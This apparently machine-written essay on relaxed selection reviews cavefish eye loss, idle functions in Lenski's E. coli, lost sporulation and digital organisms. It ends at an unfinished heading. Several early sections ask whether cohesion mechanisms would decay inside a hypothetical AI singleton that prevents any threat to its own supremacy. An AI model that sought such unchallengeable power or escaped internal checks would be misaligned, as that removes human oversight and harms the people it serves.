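# Relaxed selection and the decay of costly cooperative traits

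## Selection, drift and the question about an AI agent without rivals

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of natural selection that used to maintain a trait. Biologists apply the term to fish that lost their eyes over many generations in dark caves, to prey animals on islands without predators, and to bacteria that no longer meet the antibiotic their ancestors evolved to resist. The trait shrinks or disappears in many cases but persists for a very long time in others, and much of the research is about why.

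Some of these traits are cooperative. Most cells in an animal hold back from dividing, and honeybee workers largely leave reproduction to the queen. Both the animal and the colony have costly ways of controlling members that don't cooperate. If selection favored these controls because they helped the group compete with other groups, it relaxes when that competition ends. The same reasoning raises the question of whether such controls would also decay in a hypothetical AI system that has outlasted every competitor but whose many parts must still act together.

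### Fitness, mutation and drift

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) sets out, in general form, three conditions that together produce natural selection: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass the differences on. The second condition concerns fitness, which is the contribution that a type of individual can expect to make to later generations. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance can be genetic or cultural, so long as offspring resemble their parents in fitness, and that selection doesn't require enemies or shortages. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because the faster strain makes up a growing share of the population.

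Selection can also be quick. In evening primroses, pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other version. If nothing opposes the loss, the frequency of the weaker version after t generations is roughly its starting frequency divided by 2.7 to the power t. Lewontin calculated that it falls to a tenth of its starting frequency in 2.3 generations.

The differences come from mutation, a random change in the inherited material. Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012) explain in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* that most mutations affecting a working trait make it worse, for the same reason that it is easier to wreck a building than to put one up. Four-limbed animals, for example, probably evolved their limbs once, but their descendants have lost them dozens of times, including as many as 25 times among lizards and snakes.

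Inherited variants also become more or less common by chance, which is called drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn. If half the balls in a very large urn are red, the proportion of red balls in a draw of 1,000 will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and in a draw of ten by about 16. If each draw sets the proportions for the next urn, they change at random from round to round until eventually only one colour is left. In small populations, the proportions change more and variants are lost sooner. Drift requires heritable differences, as selection does, but in drift the differences between individuals don't affect which of them reproduce.

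### What relaxing selection does

Several sources of selection usually act on a trait at once. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) represent each source as an arrow with a direction and a strength, and the net selection on the trait as the sum of the arrows. Relaxed selection shortens or removes one arrow, but the others remain, and the change in the environment may add new ones. This makes the effects of relaxed selection harder to predict than those of a strong new pressure. We have a fair idea of what prey will evolve when a new predator arrives, but when a predator disappears, we can predict little until we know how else the prey's defence helps or harms them.

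Bushcrickets of one asexual species no longer need to hear a mate's call, and their hearing organs have shrunk and lost receptor cells. They can still hear, and Lahti and colleagues suggest that hearing may still help them avoid bats.

On a graph of fitness against the size of a trait, a trait under steady maintenance sits at the top of a hill, and any change in either direction lowers fitness. Relaxing selection may flatten the whole hill or only one side. Where there are no predators, for example, an animal loses nothing by forgetting how to flee, but it would waste energy if it fled more often. The hill may also become broader and gentler with its top in the same place, or the top may move. For example, some plants form seeds without fertilizing the egg but still need pollen to produce the seed's food store, so the best amount of pollen for them is lower than it was but still well above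 zero.

A trait can also disappear without any evolution if the cue that triggers it is absent. The organism does not express the trait but keeps the inherited capacity for it. Lahti and colleagues treat this plastic loss separately because the trait can sometimes return as soon as the cue does.

### Selection among cells and among bodies

Under Lewontin's conditions, anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its variations can evolve, including the cells of a body. If a mutation makes a cell divide when it should not, that cell leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours do. The daughters inherit the mutation, and the lineage spreads. Lewontin counted tumours as a case of natural selection among cells.

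Animals reproduce too, however, and one whose cells multiply freely is likely to die young and leave few offspring. Selection among animals therefore favours those that limit cell division. Competition among the cells of one body is within-group selection and competition among bodies is between-group selection, and here the two have opposite effects on cell division.

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes how the cells of a body cooperate. They restrain their division, die when the body needs them to, do specialized work, share resources, and look after the material around them. The paper calls a cell a cheat if it gains fitness at the cellular level by breaking these shared rules, without implying that the cell plans to. Animal bodies have layers of defence against cheats. For instance, many cells destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged. Elephants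 have several copies of a tumour-suppressing gene of which humans have one, and elephant cells respond to DNA damage by destroying themselves at a much higher rate than human cells do.

These defences have limits. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, an article that connects cancer research with the theory of cooperation, bodies suppress cheating cells only as strongly and for as long as they need to reach reproductive age in working order. This fits the general point in Lahti and colleagues' review that selection on every trait weakens as an animal ages, because the animal has fewer offspring still to come.

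### Major transitions and policing

The evolution of multicellular bodies from cells that once lived alone is an example of what biologists call a major evolutionary transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) defines such a transition by two conditions. Units that could once replicate independently can now replicate only as parts of something larger, and there is so little conflict within the larger thing that it behaves as a single individual. Other examples are genes joining into genomes, free-living bacteria becoming the mitochondria that supply energy to complex cells, and the formation of some insect colonies. Slime moulds don't qualify, because their cells gather into a fruiting body only in hard times, can live alone for many generations, and still produce cheats.

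Such transitions pose a puzzle, which *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) raises about the earliest cells. A replicating molecule that took the group's benefits and contributed nothing should have outcompeted the other molecules and ruined the group. Something had to suppress that competition, and one candidate is policing, meaning any mechanism by which a group suppresses or punishes members who gain at its expense.

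Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, give a formal version under the name of enforcement. Take an individual with n partners. Partner i is selfish to the degree zᵢ, and βᵢ measures how much that partner's selfishness matters to the individual's fitness. The selfishness the individual experiences is then

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

and an investment a enforces cooperation if y falls as a rises. There are two ways to bring y down. An enforcer can change the β terms by dealing less with selfish partners, as the bobtail squid does when it keeps out bacteria that fail to produce light. Or it can change the z terms, the behaviour itself. Honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid, and they do it so thoroughly that a worker gains almost nothing by laying.

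Researchers dispute how far the transitions depended on policing. Close kinship can also prevent much of the conflict that policing suppresses. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rB − C > 0, where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the recipient and r their relatedness. Cells that descend from a single fertilized egg are clones, with r equal to 1, so they have little to compete over. West and colleagues observe that permanent multicellularity, and insect societies with committed workers, arose only from clonal groups or from families whose mother had one mate. They conclude that policing had a limited role in transitions within a species, except in bees, ants and wasps, where it completed some transitions that kinship had begun.

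Ågren and colleagues emphasize kinship less. Kinship cannot reconcile partners that are not kin, such as the different genes in a genome or a host cell and the bacteria inside it, and even clones mutate. When a self-copying stretch of DNA called the P element spread through American fruit flies, the flies evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. West and colleagues ask mainly what allowed a new kind of individual to form, while Ågren and colleagues ask what restores cooperation when a selfish variant appears, which matters more for a group that already exists. The conditions that limit conflict at the start also do not always last. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that many organisms thrive without a single-cell stage in their life cycle and without a separate line of reproductive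 cells, the two features biologists usually credit with keeping cells cooperative.

A cohesion mechanism is anything that keeps the parts of a collective acting as one agent. Examples are policing, shared descent, and the kind of mutual dependence that leaves a mitochondrion unable to reproduce outside its cell.

### An agent without rivals

The standard term for an agent without competitors is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anything else to stop. "Unrivaled agent" means the same thing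 but emphasizes the lack of competitors.

Bostrom's singleton need not be monolithic. Like a liberal state, it may contain many kinds of agents with their own goals, and a machine singleton might even run evolutionary processes inside itself to increase its internal diversity. But it lacks a safeguard that ordinary states have. When one state among many stagnates, others may overtake it, invade it or serve as a model for its reformers, whereas a singleton that goes bad has no other states around it to do this. Bostrom nevertheless thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. A singleton has the power to do this by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the power would last.

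Suppose that competition with other agents built an AI agent's cohesion mechanisms, or at least maintained them, because rivals would have exploited any agent whose parts worked against one another. Once the last rival is gone, disunity no longer carries this penalty. Do the mechanisms then decay, or does something else maintain them? Answering this requires identifying what varies inside such an agent and passes from copy to copy, whether component programs or successive versions of the whole, because neither selection nor drift can act without heritable variation.

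### Three meanings of "decay"

We also have to specify which kind of decay we mean, since the word can refer to random loss of a trait, its replacement by variants that use fewer resources, or takeover by cheats.

Random loss occurs when damage to a trait no longer reduces fitness. Harmful mutations that selection used to remove now stay in the population, and drift makes some of them common. Selection doesn't favour the loss, so it tends to be slow. Lahti and colleagues cite a comparison of trembling aspen clones that found less viable pollen in older clones. The difference corresponded to a decline in sexual fitness of between 0.0001 and 0.001 a year.

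A trait that burdens its carriers can disappear much faster, because individuals without it do better. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide by making an altered form of an enzyme that their nerves need. The altered enzyme works less well, and where nobody sprays, resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage because they can be smaller as adults, survive winter less well and be killed by predators more often. Selection then favours the ordinary type. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that looked for selection against a disused trait found it. If a cohesion mechanism disappeared in this way, the collective would be relieved of a burden and might be no worse off until something tested its cohesion.

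Cheats take over when part of the collective gains by exploiting the rest. Selection within the group then acts directly against cooperation, and the group gets worse at surviving while the cheats multiply. This can follow from the other kinds of decay, if policing has already weakened because it was unused or took too many resources. It can also begin while policing still works fully, if a variant happens to evade it. Ågren and colleagues give the example of honeybee worker lineages that lay their own eggs and escape detection. These lineages can destroy whole colonies and devastate apiaries.

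## How an unused trait decays: cavefish eyes and idle bacterial functions

A trait that is no longer useful can disappear in three ways. It can be lost at random through mutation accumulation, as described earlier. If maintaining the trait reduces fitness, selection can replace it with less burdensome variants. The trait can also disappear through pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. If a mutation improves another trait but shrinks the unused one, selection for the improvement also removes the unused trait.

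All three can produce the same eyeless animal, but they differ greatly in speed and in what sets that speed. Biologists have tried to tell them apart mainly by studying a small Mexican fish that lives in both rivers and caves, and microbes that they can grow for thousands of generations.

### Old costs and new costs

Lahti and colleagues divide the costs of a trait into two kinds. A constitutive cost is present wherever an organism has the trait, even where the trait is useful and its benefit is larger. The most general constitutive cost is the energy needed to build and run the trait. A contingent cost arises only in some environments, which may include the one where the trait became useless. Threespine sticklebacks, for example, have bony plates that protect them from predatory fish in the sea. Lakes hold fewer such predators, and sticklebacks that are developing plates grow more slowly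 in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains fewer of the ions they need to build them. Similarly, legs hindered the ancestors of whales only once they spent much of their time swimming.

Researchers could in principle measure a constitutive cost before selection relaxes and use it to estimate how strongly selection will act against the trait afterwards. They can't do this for a contingent cost, which doesn't exist in the old environment.

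Constitutive costs can also shrink while a trait is in use, because selection favours mutations that reduce them. An older trait has had longer to accumulate such mutations. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of the costs of insecticide resistance fell between 1999 and 2005. Lahti and colleagues suggest that resistance to the drug chloroquine may now have such a low cost in some malaria parasites that it will persist after people stop using the drug.

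Pleiotropy can speed up the loss of a trait or prevent it. Fruit flies that evolve to reproduce earlier become worse at surviving hunger and drought, so selection for early reproduction reduces their resistance in a laboratory, where they face neither. The opposite happens when an unused trait shares genes or a developmental pathway with a trait that still matters. Selection then removes mutations that damage the unused trait because they would also damage the useful one. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy. Nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population when they wrote in 2009, but they proposed a way to look for it. If selection still removes harmful mutations from the genes behind a seemingly useless trait, something must depend on those genes. Dodder, a parasitic plant, appears to be such a case, because selection still strongly protects its genes for photosynthesis.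 However, the test can't distinguish buttressing pleiotropy from a hidden use of the trait itself.

A genetic link to a trait still in use can preserve an unused trait only while the link lasts. If the unused trait reduces fitness, selection will favour any mutation that separates the two. If both traits fall out of use together, the link speeds their loss because the benefit of reducing one extends to the other. Shared genes link the eyes of cavefish and the bony sockets around them in this way.

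### How long each route takes

The speed of the first two routes is the number of new loss mutations in each generation multiplied by the chance that each one fixes, meaning it spreads until every member of the population carries it.

Take a population of N breeding individuals with two copies of each gene, and let u be the chance that a working copy mutates into a broken one in a given generation. About 2Nu new broken copies then appear per generation. If a broken copy makes no difference to fitness, it has the same chance as any of the other copies of becoming the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future, which is 1/(2N). The rate at which neutral losses fix is therefore

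2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

The population size cancels out. A large population produces more mutations than a small one, but each is less likely to fix.

Now suppose that a broken copy saves a cost and raises its carrier's fitness by a small fraction s. As long as the population isn't too small, such a mutation has a chance of about 2s of fixing. Even a useful mutation usually vanishes while it is rare, because its few carriers may happen to leave no offspring. With s at 0.01, about 98 in 100 disappear. The rate is now

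2Nu × 2s = 4Nus

Suppose the population size N is 10,000, the rate u of loss mutations is one in a million, and the advantage s of losing the trait is 0.01. Drift fixes an average of 0.000001 loss mutations per generation, for an expected wait of about 1,000,000 generations. Selection fixes 4 × 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.0004 per generation, for an expected wait of about 2,500. These are the waits for the successful mutation to appear. Its spread through the population takes roughly another 2,000 generations under selection and 40,000 under drift, which doesn't change the comparison much.

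The second formula fails when Ns is well below 1. Drift takes about 2N generations to fix or eliminate a variant at a middling frequency. Each generation, selection shifts the odds towards the favoured variant by a factor of about 1 + s, so its effect over the whole period adds up to about 2Ns. If that total is small, drift fixes or eliminates the variant before selection has changed its frequency much. A more exact formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which covers both cases, gives the chance of fixation as (1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻⁴ᴺˢ). For small s, it leads to the rates below, in multiples of the neutral rate u.

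| Ns | Rate if losing the trait saves s | Rate if losing the trait costs s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 40 | practically 0 |

In a population of ten, a saving of 0.01 gives an Ns of 0.1 and hardly speeds up the loss. In a population of 10,000, a saving has equally little effect only if it is as small as one part in 100,000. The last column covers selection that has weakened but not vanished. In the population of 10,000, a trait that still helps its carriers by one part in 100,000 decays at 81 per cent of the rate of a useless one. In a population of a million, the same benefit raises Ns to 10 and preserves the trait. A useful trait can therefore decay if its benefit is small compared with 1/N.

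These waits assume that a single gene is at risk and that the population has to wait for new mutations. Both assumptions often fail. If damage to any of 100 genes would harm the trait, and each gene is damaged at a rate of one in a million per generation, the expected wait for the first neutral loss falls to 10,000 generations. The trait can also decay without new mutations. In the worm *Limnodrilus*, resistance to cadmium fell sharply within 9 to 18 generations after a polluted site was cleaned up. Lahti and colleagues think many worms without resistance probably moved in from outside, so their variants could spread at once.

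### Which way the cave variants point

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has eyes and dark pigment cells in surface streams but is blind and pale in caves. The two forms can still interbreed. *Gene flow and population structure in the Mexican blind cavefish complex* concludes that the cave populations in the region it covers arose independently at least five times, from two ancestral stocks. The fish has therefore lost its eyes repeatedly. According to the review *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, the embryos of every cave vertebrate examined first form a normal lens and a layered retina, which then degenerate.

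Darwin could not imagine how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed their loss to disuse alone. Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, tested this by crossing fish from the Pachón cave with fish from nearby streams. They bred the hybrids with one another to obtain 539 fish with different mixtures of cave and surface genes. They then compared the fish's measurements with 178 markers spread over the chromosomes and located regions that affected eye size, lens size and the number of pigment cells.

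After merging overlapping genetic regions, Protas and colleagues found twelve that affected the size of the eye or lens, and the cave variant reduced it at all twelve. Thirteen regions affected the number of pigment cells, which the cave variant reduced at eight and increased at five. Selection against a trait should keep only the variants that reduce it, while drift favours neither direction. The researchers concluded that eyes shrank mainly through selection, and that pigment faded through drift or as a side effect of selection on other traits.

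The inference depends on how often new mutations shrink the eye rather than enlarge it. If half of all mutations that affect eye size enlarged it, twelve reductions out of twelve would occur by chance once in 4,096 tries. But random damage to the genes for a complex organ is more likely to shrink the organ than to enlarge it. If nine in ten mutations reduced eye size, drift alone would produce twelve reductions out of twelve about 28 per cent of the time. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan make essentially this objection to a later version of the test in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, arguing that the uniform direction may come from the kind of mutation that arises.

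The contrast with pigment has moderate statistical support, since a difference as large as 12 to 0 against 8 to 5 would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Pigment is also a poor example of drift. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus cave x surface hybrids* reports that losing vision makes hybrids darker. A fish uses sight to match its colour to its surroundings, and without sight its pituitary gland constantly releases the hormone that stimulates melanin production. Some cave variants that seem to increase pigment may therefore do so only because they impair vision.

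Selection may have acted on pigment as well. Damage to the gene *oca2* causes albinism in several cave populations. Culver and colleagues describe experiments in which surface fish with the gene disabled turned albino and slept less, which might leave more time for feeding. They also describe genetic data that suggest selection has favoured the cave versions of the gene. If so, drift does not fully explain the loss of pigment, and Protas and colleagues' contrast is somewhat weaker.

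### What an eye costs in the dark

Selection can remove eyes directly only if having them is a burden. Sceptics had argued that growing an eye takes little energy, and that cavefish use most of that energy anyway because their embryos begin to form eyes. Protas and colleagues replied that the burden lies in maintaining the eye. The retina uses energy faster than the brain does, and vertebrates replace a tenth of its light-sensitive discs every day. It also consumes about 50 per cent more oxygen in darkness than in light, because its cells must hold an electrical charge until light arrives. An eye therefore imposes a constitutive burden, which surface fish also bear, and a contingent one that increases in a cave.

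Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* that the eyes and the part of the brain that processes vision account for 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish. The share falls to 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, because eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. Young fish would therefore gain the most from having no eyes.

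A year earlier, the same team had reported another energy saving in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014). They measured oxygen use at a fixed swimming speed and found that surface fish raised their metabolism during what would have been daytime, even in constant darkness, while Pachón cavefish did not. With each form in its natural light conditions, the lack of a daily rhythm saved the cavefish 27 per cent in energy use. Selection for saving energy is more plausible because several costly systems have changed to use less of it.

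How many more offspring a fish leaves by saving 15 per cent of its resting energy depends on how scarce food is, so the saving alone does not give the selection coefficient. Observers of these caves disagree about how scarce food is. Culver and colleagues report that Charles Breder, who studied the fish in their caves in the mid-twentieth century, doubted that the fish were short of food. They add that conditions may have differed when the fish first arrived, and that darkness makes food hard to find even where it is plentiful.

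*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that cave-dwelling *Eigenmannia*, South American fish that generate electric fields, produce stronger fields on average than their surface relatives. Such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, so the paper infers that the cave fish have enough food and lost their eyes through neutral change rather than selection to save energy. This doesn't quite follow. The fish use their electric sense to navigate and find food, and they could still benefit from saving the energy that useless eyes consume.

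### Eyes traded for taste buds

A different explanation involves the developmental gene *sonic hedgehog*, which helps to lay out the middle of the face, including the jaws and taste buds. Cavefish embryos express it over a wider area than surface fish embryos do. When researchers increased its activity on one side of surface fish embryos, the eye on that side failed to develop properly. Raising its activity early in development also affects jaw size and produces more taste buds. If selection in caves favoured fish that were better at finding food by taste, the eyes could have disappeared as a by-product, even if having them did not reduce the fish's fitness.

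It is well established that the gene can have both effects, but much less certain that selection for feeding caused the eye loss. Protas and colleagues tested part of this idea with their cross. Six of the twelve eye regions overlapped with regions that affected jaws, teeth or taste buds. The other six explained much more of the variation in eye size, about 23 per cent against 9 per cent. Fish with smaller eyes also had at most slightly more taste buds. No eye region lay near *sonic hedgehog*, so a mutation in that gene is unlikely to be directly responsible, though something that regulates it could be. The trade-off may have contributed to eye loss, but on this evidence it can't be the whole cause.

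A similar dispute followed *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression in blind cavefish*. Some cavefish swim towards vibrating objects, which helps them catch prey in the dark. The study found two chromosome regions that influenced both this behaviour and eye size, and proposed that selection for the behaviour had reduced the eyes. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, objected that the analysis did not establish pleiotropy, in which one gene affects both traits, and that it ignored many other variants in the same regions. A chromosome region can contain hundreds of genes, and two neighbouring genes, one for each trait, would produce the same overlap. To settle the matter, researchers would have to identify the individual genes and edit them one at a time. They have done this for *oca2* but not for most of the eye variants.

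### Immigrants with working eyes

Surface fish swim into many caves and breed there, bringing working eye genes with them. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, calculated how strong selection would have to be to keep a cave population blind despite this influx. In each generation of their model, selection first favours fish with blindness variants. A fraction m of the adults then comes from the surface, where such variants are rare. Finally, mutation turns some working eye genes into blindness variants.

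Without selection, blindness variants become the majority only if mutation breaks genes faster than immigrants bring in working copies. This requires an immigration rate (m) below roughly the mutation rate (u). Cartwright and colleagues assumed a mutation rate of about one in a million, whereas estimates of immigration into the Mexican caves are at least 100 times higher, ranging from one in 10,000 to one in 100 per generation.

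With selection, suppose that k genes contribute equally to blindness, and let s now stand for the total advantage of a fish that has only blindness variants at all of them. Each gene then accounts for only a fraction of s, while immigration restores working copies at every gene at the full rate. Blindness variants become the majority if

s > 4km

With the twelve regions that Protas and colleagues found, the selective advantage s must exceed 48 times the immigration rate m. Across the range of immigration estimates, this requires an advantage between 0.005 and 0.5. For the variants to reach a frequency of 90 per cent, s must be five times higher, and at the top of the range a blind fish would need more than three times the offspring of a sighted one. The lower part of the range is realistic. Culver and colleagues cite a separate 2018 study that found a coefficient of about 0.01.

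An advantage of that size should be detectable in the laboratory, yet earlier experiments had found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish, in the light or in the dark. Cartwright and colleagues suggest, as the zoologist Ray Lankester had some ninety years before, that sighted fish may swim towards the light and leave the cave. Their departure would have the same effect on the cave population as selection against eyes, although no fish dies or starves for having them. If sighted fish were even 2 per cent more likely to leave, this would considerably help blindness to evolve. The model gives strong reason to think that something systematically removes sighted fish from caves with regular immigration, but it cannot identify the cause.

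Its argument against drift applies only to caves that receive immigrants. In a completely isolated cave, mutation alone will eventually blind the fish, so it can explain their blindness if enough time has passed.

### Genes that simply broke

Culver and colleagues quote a formula for the chance that a neutral broken copy has fixed by generation t:

P = 1 − (4Nu + 1)e⁻ᵘᵗ

The calculation gives very different answers for different plausible inputs. With a population of 200 and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the chance of loss by drift after 10,000 generations is about 9 per cent. (The review reports 63 per cent for effectively the same inputs, but reaching that figure would take about ten times as many generations.) Recent estimates of the time since cave and surface populations separated run from 161,000 to 191,000 generations, which raises the chance to between 80 and 85 per cent. With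 Cartwright and colleagues' mutation rate of one in a million, it drops to about 15 per cent. If the fish have been in the caves for 5 million generations, as Cartwright and colleagues assume, loss by drift is almost certain even at that lower rate. Such a calculation can show that drift could have caused the loss, but it can hardly establish that it did.

Genome sequences provide more direct evidence. In a 2025 study, a team led by Emma Roback and Suzanne McGaugh sequenced 138 Mexican tetras from twelve populations and looked for mutations that make a cell stop reading a gene too early, which usually leaves the gene useless. According to a summary by the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, as many as 30 per cent of these mutations had reached high frequency in some cave populations, compared with less than 2 per cent in any surface population. The affected genes also varied more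 than usual within cave populations, as expected if selection had stopped removing mutations from them. Relaxed selection seemed to explain most of the build-up of these mutations.

One of the exceptions was *pde6c*, a gene involved in light detection that mammals living underground have lost independently. When the team disabled it in surface fish, the fish grew smaller eyes and responded less to moving patterns. Smaller eyes save energy, so selection could have favoured the broken gene, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

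Selectionists and neutralists have long disagreed, but their evidence can be reconciled. Selection could have caused the loss of the eye by favoring a few variants with large effects on it, because they saved energy, improved feeding or kept fish from leaving the cave. Once the fish were blind, dozens of other vision genes would no longer have had a function, and mutations could accumulate in them at the neutral rate. These mutations would account for most of the broken genes. No study has reconstructed this sequence directly, and drift may have played a larger role in very isolated caves.

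The dispute has lasted so long partly because, as Culver and colleagues complain, most tests look for only one process. Studies of pleiotropy leave out neutral mutation, and studies of neutral mutation test whether drift could explain the data, but not whether selection would explain them better. Horst Wilkens, who argued for drift for nearly fifty years, relied heavily on the observation that eyes vary more among hybrids and recent cave colonists. Relaxed selection increases variation, but so do immigration and selection that favours both extremes. Culver and colleagues expect that both selection and neutral mutation contributed substantially to the loss of eyes and pigment.

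Sumner-Rooney, in *The kingdom of the blind*, suggests that selection should dominate the early stages of a costly trait's decay and drift the later ones. When an animal with elaborate eyes enters a dark cave, the eyes reduce its fitness far more than they help it, so selection against them is strong. As the eyes shrink, further reduction brings less benefit, so selection weakens and drift matters more. A vestige may survive if the remaining genes also have other functions (pleiotropy), because disabling them would cause damage elsewhere.

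### Unused foods in Lenski's *E. coli*

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment lets researchers watch evolution as it happens, whereas in caves they have to infer it from the results. Since 1988 his laboratory has kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one ancestor, in flasks where glucose is the main food. The bacteria have had almost no use for the ability to digest other sugars and acids. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) asked whether adapting to one environment necessarily causes losses in others, and which genetic mechanism causes those losses.

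In *The population genetics of ecological specialization in evolving Escherichia coli populations* (2000), Cooper and Lenski compared two explanations for the decay of unused functions over 20,000 generations. If mutation accumulation caused the decay, it should have been faster in the several populations that had evolved unusually high mutation rates. If pleiotropy caused it, because mutations that helped on glucose harmed growth on other foods, most losses should have come early, while the bacteria were adapting fastest. The high-mutation populations had not lost significantly more, and most of the losses had come early. Cooper and Lenski concluded that pleiotropy was the more important cause and that drift played a smaller part.

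The test works because the flasks hold hundreds of millions of cells. By the formulas above, both routes speed up as the mutation rate u rises. But in populations this large, helpful mutations are always arising and competing with one another, so a higher mutation rate speeds up adaptation only a little. Neutral damage still increases in proportion to u.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs*, repeated the comparison after 50,000 generations and came to the opposite conclusion. They measured how fast the cells grew on each food, whereas the earlier work had relied on a rapid screen of how much the cells respired. They found far fewer declines than the screen had indicated, and on some foods the evolved bacteria grew better than their ancestor. Most of the declines were in the populations with high mutation rates, so they attributed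 most of the erosion to the build-up of neutral mutations.

*The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary by a co-author of the 2000 study, adds that the early populations hadn't become specialists. Over the first 2,000 generations, they improved on other foods more often than they got worse. In the best-studied clone from that time, the respiration screen showed 171 relative gains and only 32 losses, and even those losses didn't make it less fit than its ancestor. The commentary also explains why idle functions might last, describing buttressing pleiotropy without using the term. A bacterium that feeds on glucose must still make all its other components, so selection continues to protect the pathways for building them, and some pathways for digesting other foods share steps with these.

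*Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. X. Quantifying the fundamental and realized niche* (Cooper, 2002) reports that the twelve populations did later tend to lose function on other foods, by 10,000 generations. The disagreement is over how many of these losses reduced growth and what caused them. Leiby and Marx have the better measurement and 30,000 more generations of decay, so their conclusion deserves more weight. It also fits the expected pace of neutral decay. At ordinary mutation rates, 50,000 generations is a short time for a single gene, so most idle functions should still work.

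"Drift" has a slightly different meaning in these flasks. They hold so many cells that random fluctuation alone would take far more than 50,000 generations to fix a neutral mutation. But the bacteria reproduce without mixing their genes, so when the descendants of a cell with a very useful mutation take over the flask, they carry along whatever neutral damage that cell had. Chance determines which cell gets the useful mutation, so neutral damage still fixes at the rate u.

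### Lost spores and digital organisms

*Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium found in soil and guts, survives starvation by turning into a tough, dormant spore. This process, called sporulation, is demanding. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication of a Bacillus subtilis natural isolate* reports that it takes seven to eight hours and requires the cell to change the activity of over 10 per cent of its genome. The paper also reports that bacteria grown in a laboratory without selection for sporulation become worse at it.

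In *The roles of mutation accumulation and selection in loss of sporulation in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2007), Maughan and colleagues analysed five populations that had spent 6,000 generations in conditions where they did not need to form spores. Using simulations and statistical regression, they found that mutation alone was enough to explain the loss of sporulation in four of the populations. Only the fifth showed evidence that selection had also contributed.

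Sporulation depends on many genes, so a neutral process could eliminate it in only 6,000 generations. If damage to any of 200 genes could prevent sporulation, and each broke at a rate of one in a million per generation, the expected wait for a disabling mutation would be 5,000 generations. Traits that need many working parts are thus at particular risk from mutation accumulation, even if maintaining them does not reduce fitness. However, Maughan and colleagues showed only that drift was sufficient to explain the loss in the four populations, the kind of one-sided result that Culver and colleagues criticize in the cavefish literature.

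Selection can remove sporulation much faster. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) moved replicate populations to fresh food eleven times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling. The replicates changed in the same way, in behaviour and genes, which would be unlikely under drift. A spore has to germinate before it can use new food, and by then its neighbours are already dividing. Sporulating too readily is therefore a disadvantage where food keeps returning, so selection acted against the trait as well as ceasing to maintain it.

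Many bacterial lineages have independently lost sporulation in nature. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* describes the relative importance of drift and selection in these losses as unresolved. A bacterium that never forms a spore still copies the genes for it at every division. The resulting reduction in fitness (s) is tiny, but bacterial populations can be enormous. If s is one in a million and the population size (N) is a hundred million, Ns is 100, and selection could favour cells that have deleted the genes.

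Self-copying computer programs let experimenters examine each mutation as it happens. In *Ecological specialization and adaptive decay in digital organisms* (2007), Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski studied programs that mutate, compete and gain processing time by performing calculations. They moved generalists, which could do several kinds of calculation, into an environment that rewarded only one. As the programs got better at that one, they often lost the others. Most of the losses came from neutral or harmful mutations, so mutation accumulation was the main cause. Beneficial mutations were comparatively rare, but each was more likely than a neutral or harmful mutation to destroy an unused function.

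## Island prey: which defences fade and which persist

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk up to them, a behaviour biologists call island tameness. He thought they had lost costly escape responses because few or no predators lived there. Island tameness is harder to interpret than the loss of sight in fish or of spores in bacteria, because animals partly learn to fear predators. A population can lose its fear through lack of experience as well as through evolution.

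### How researchers measure fear

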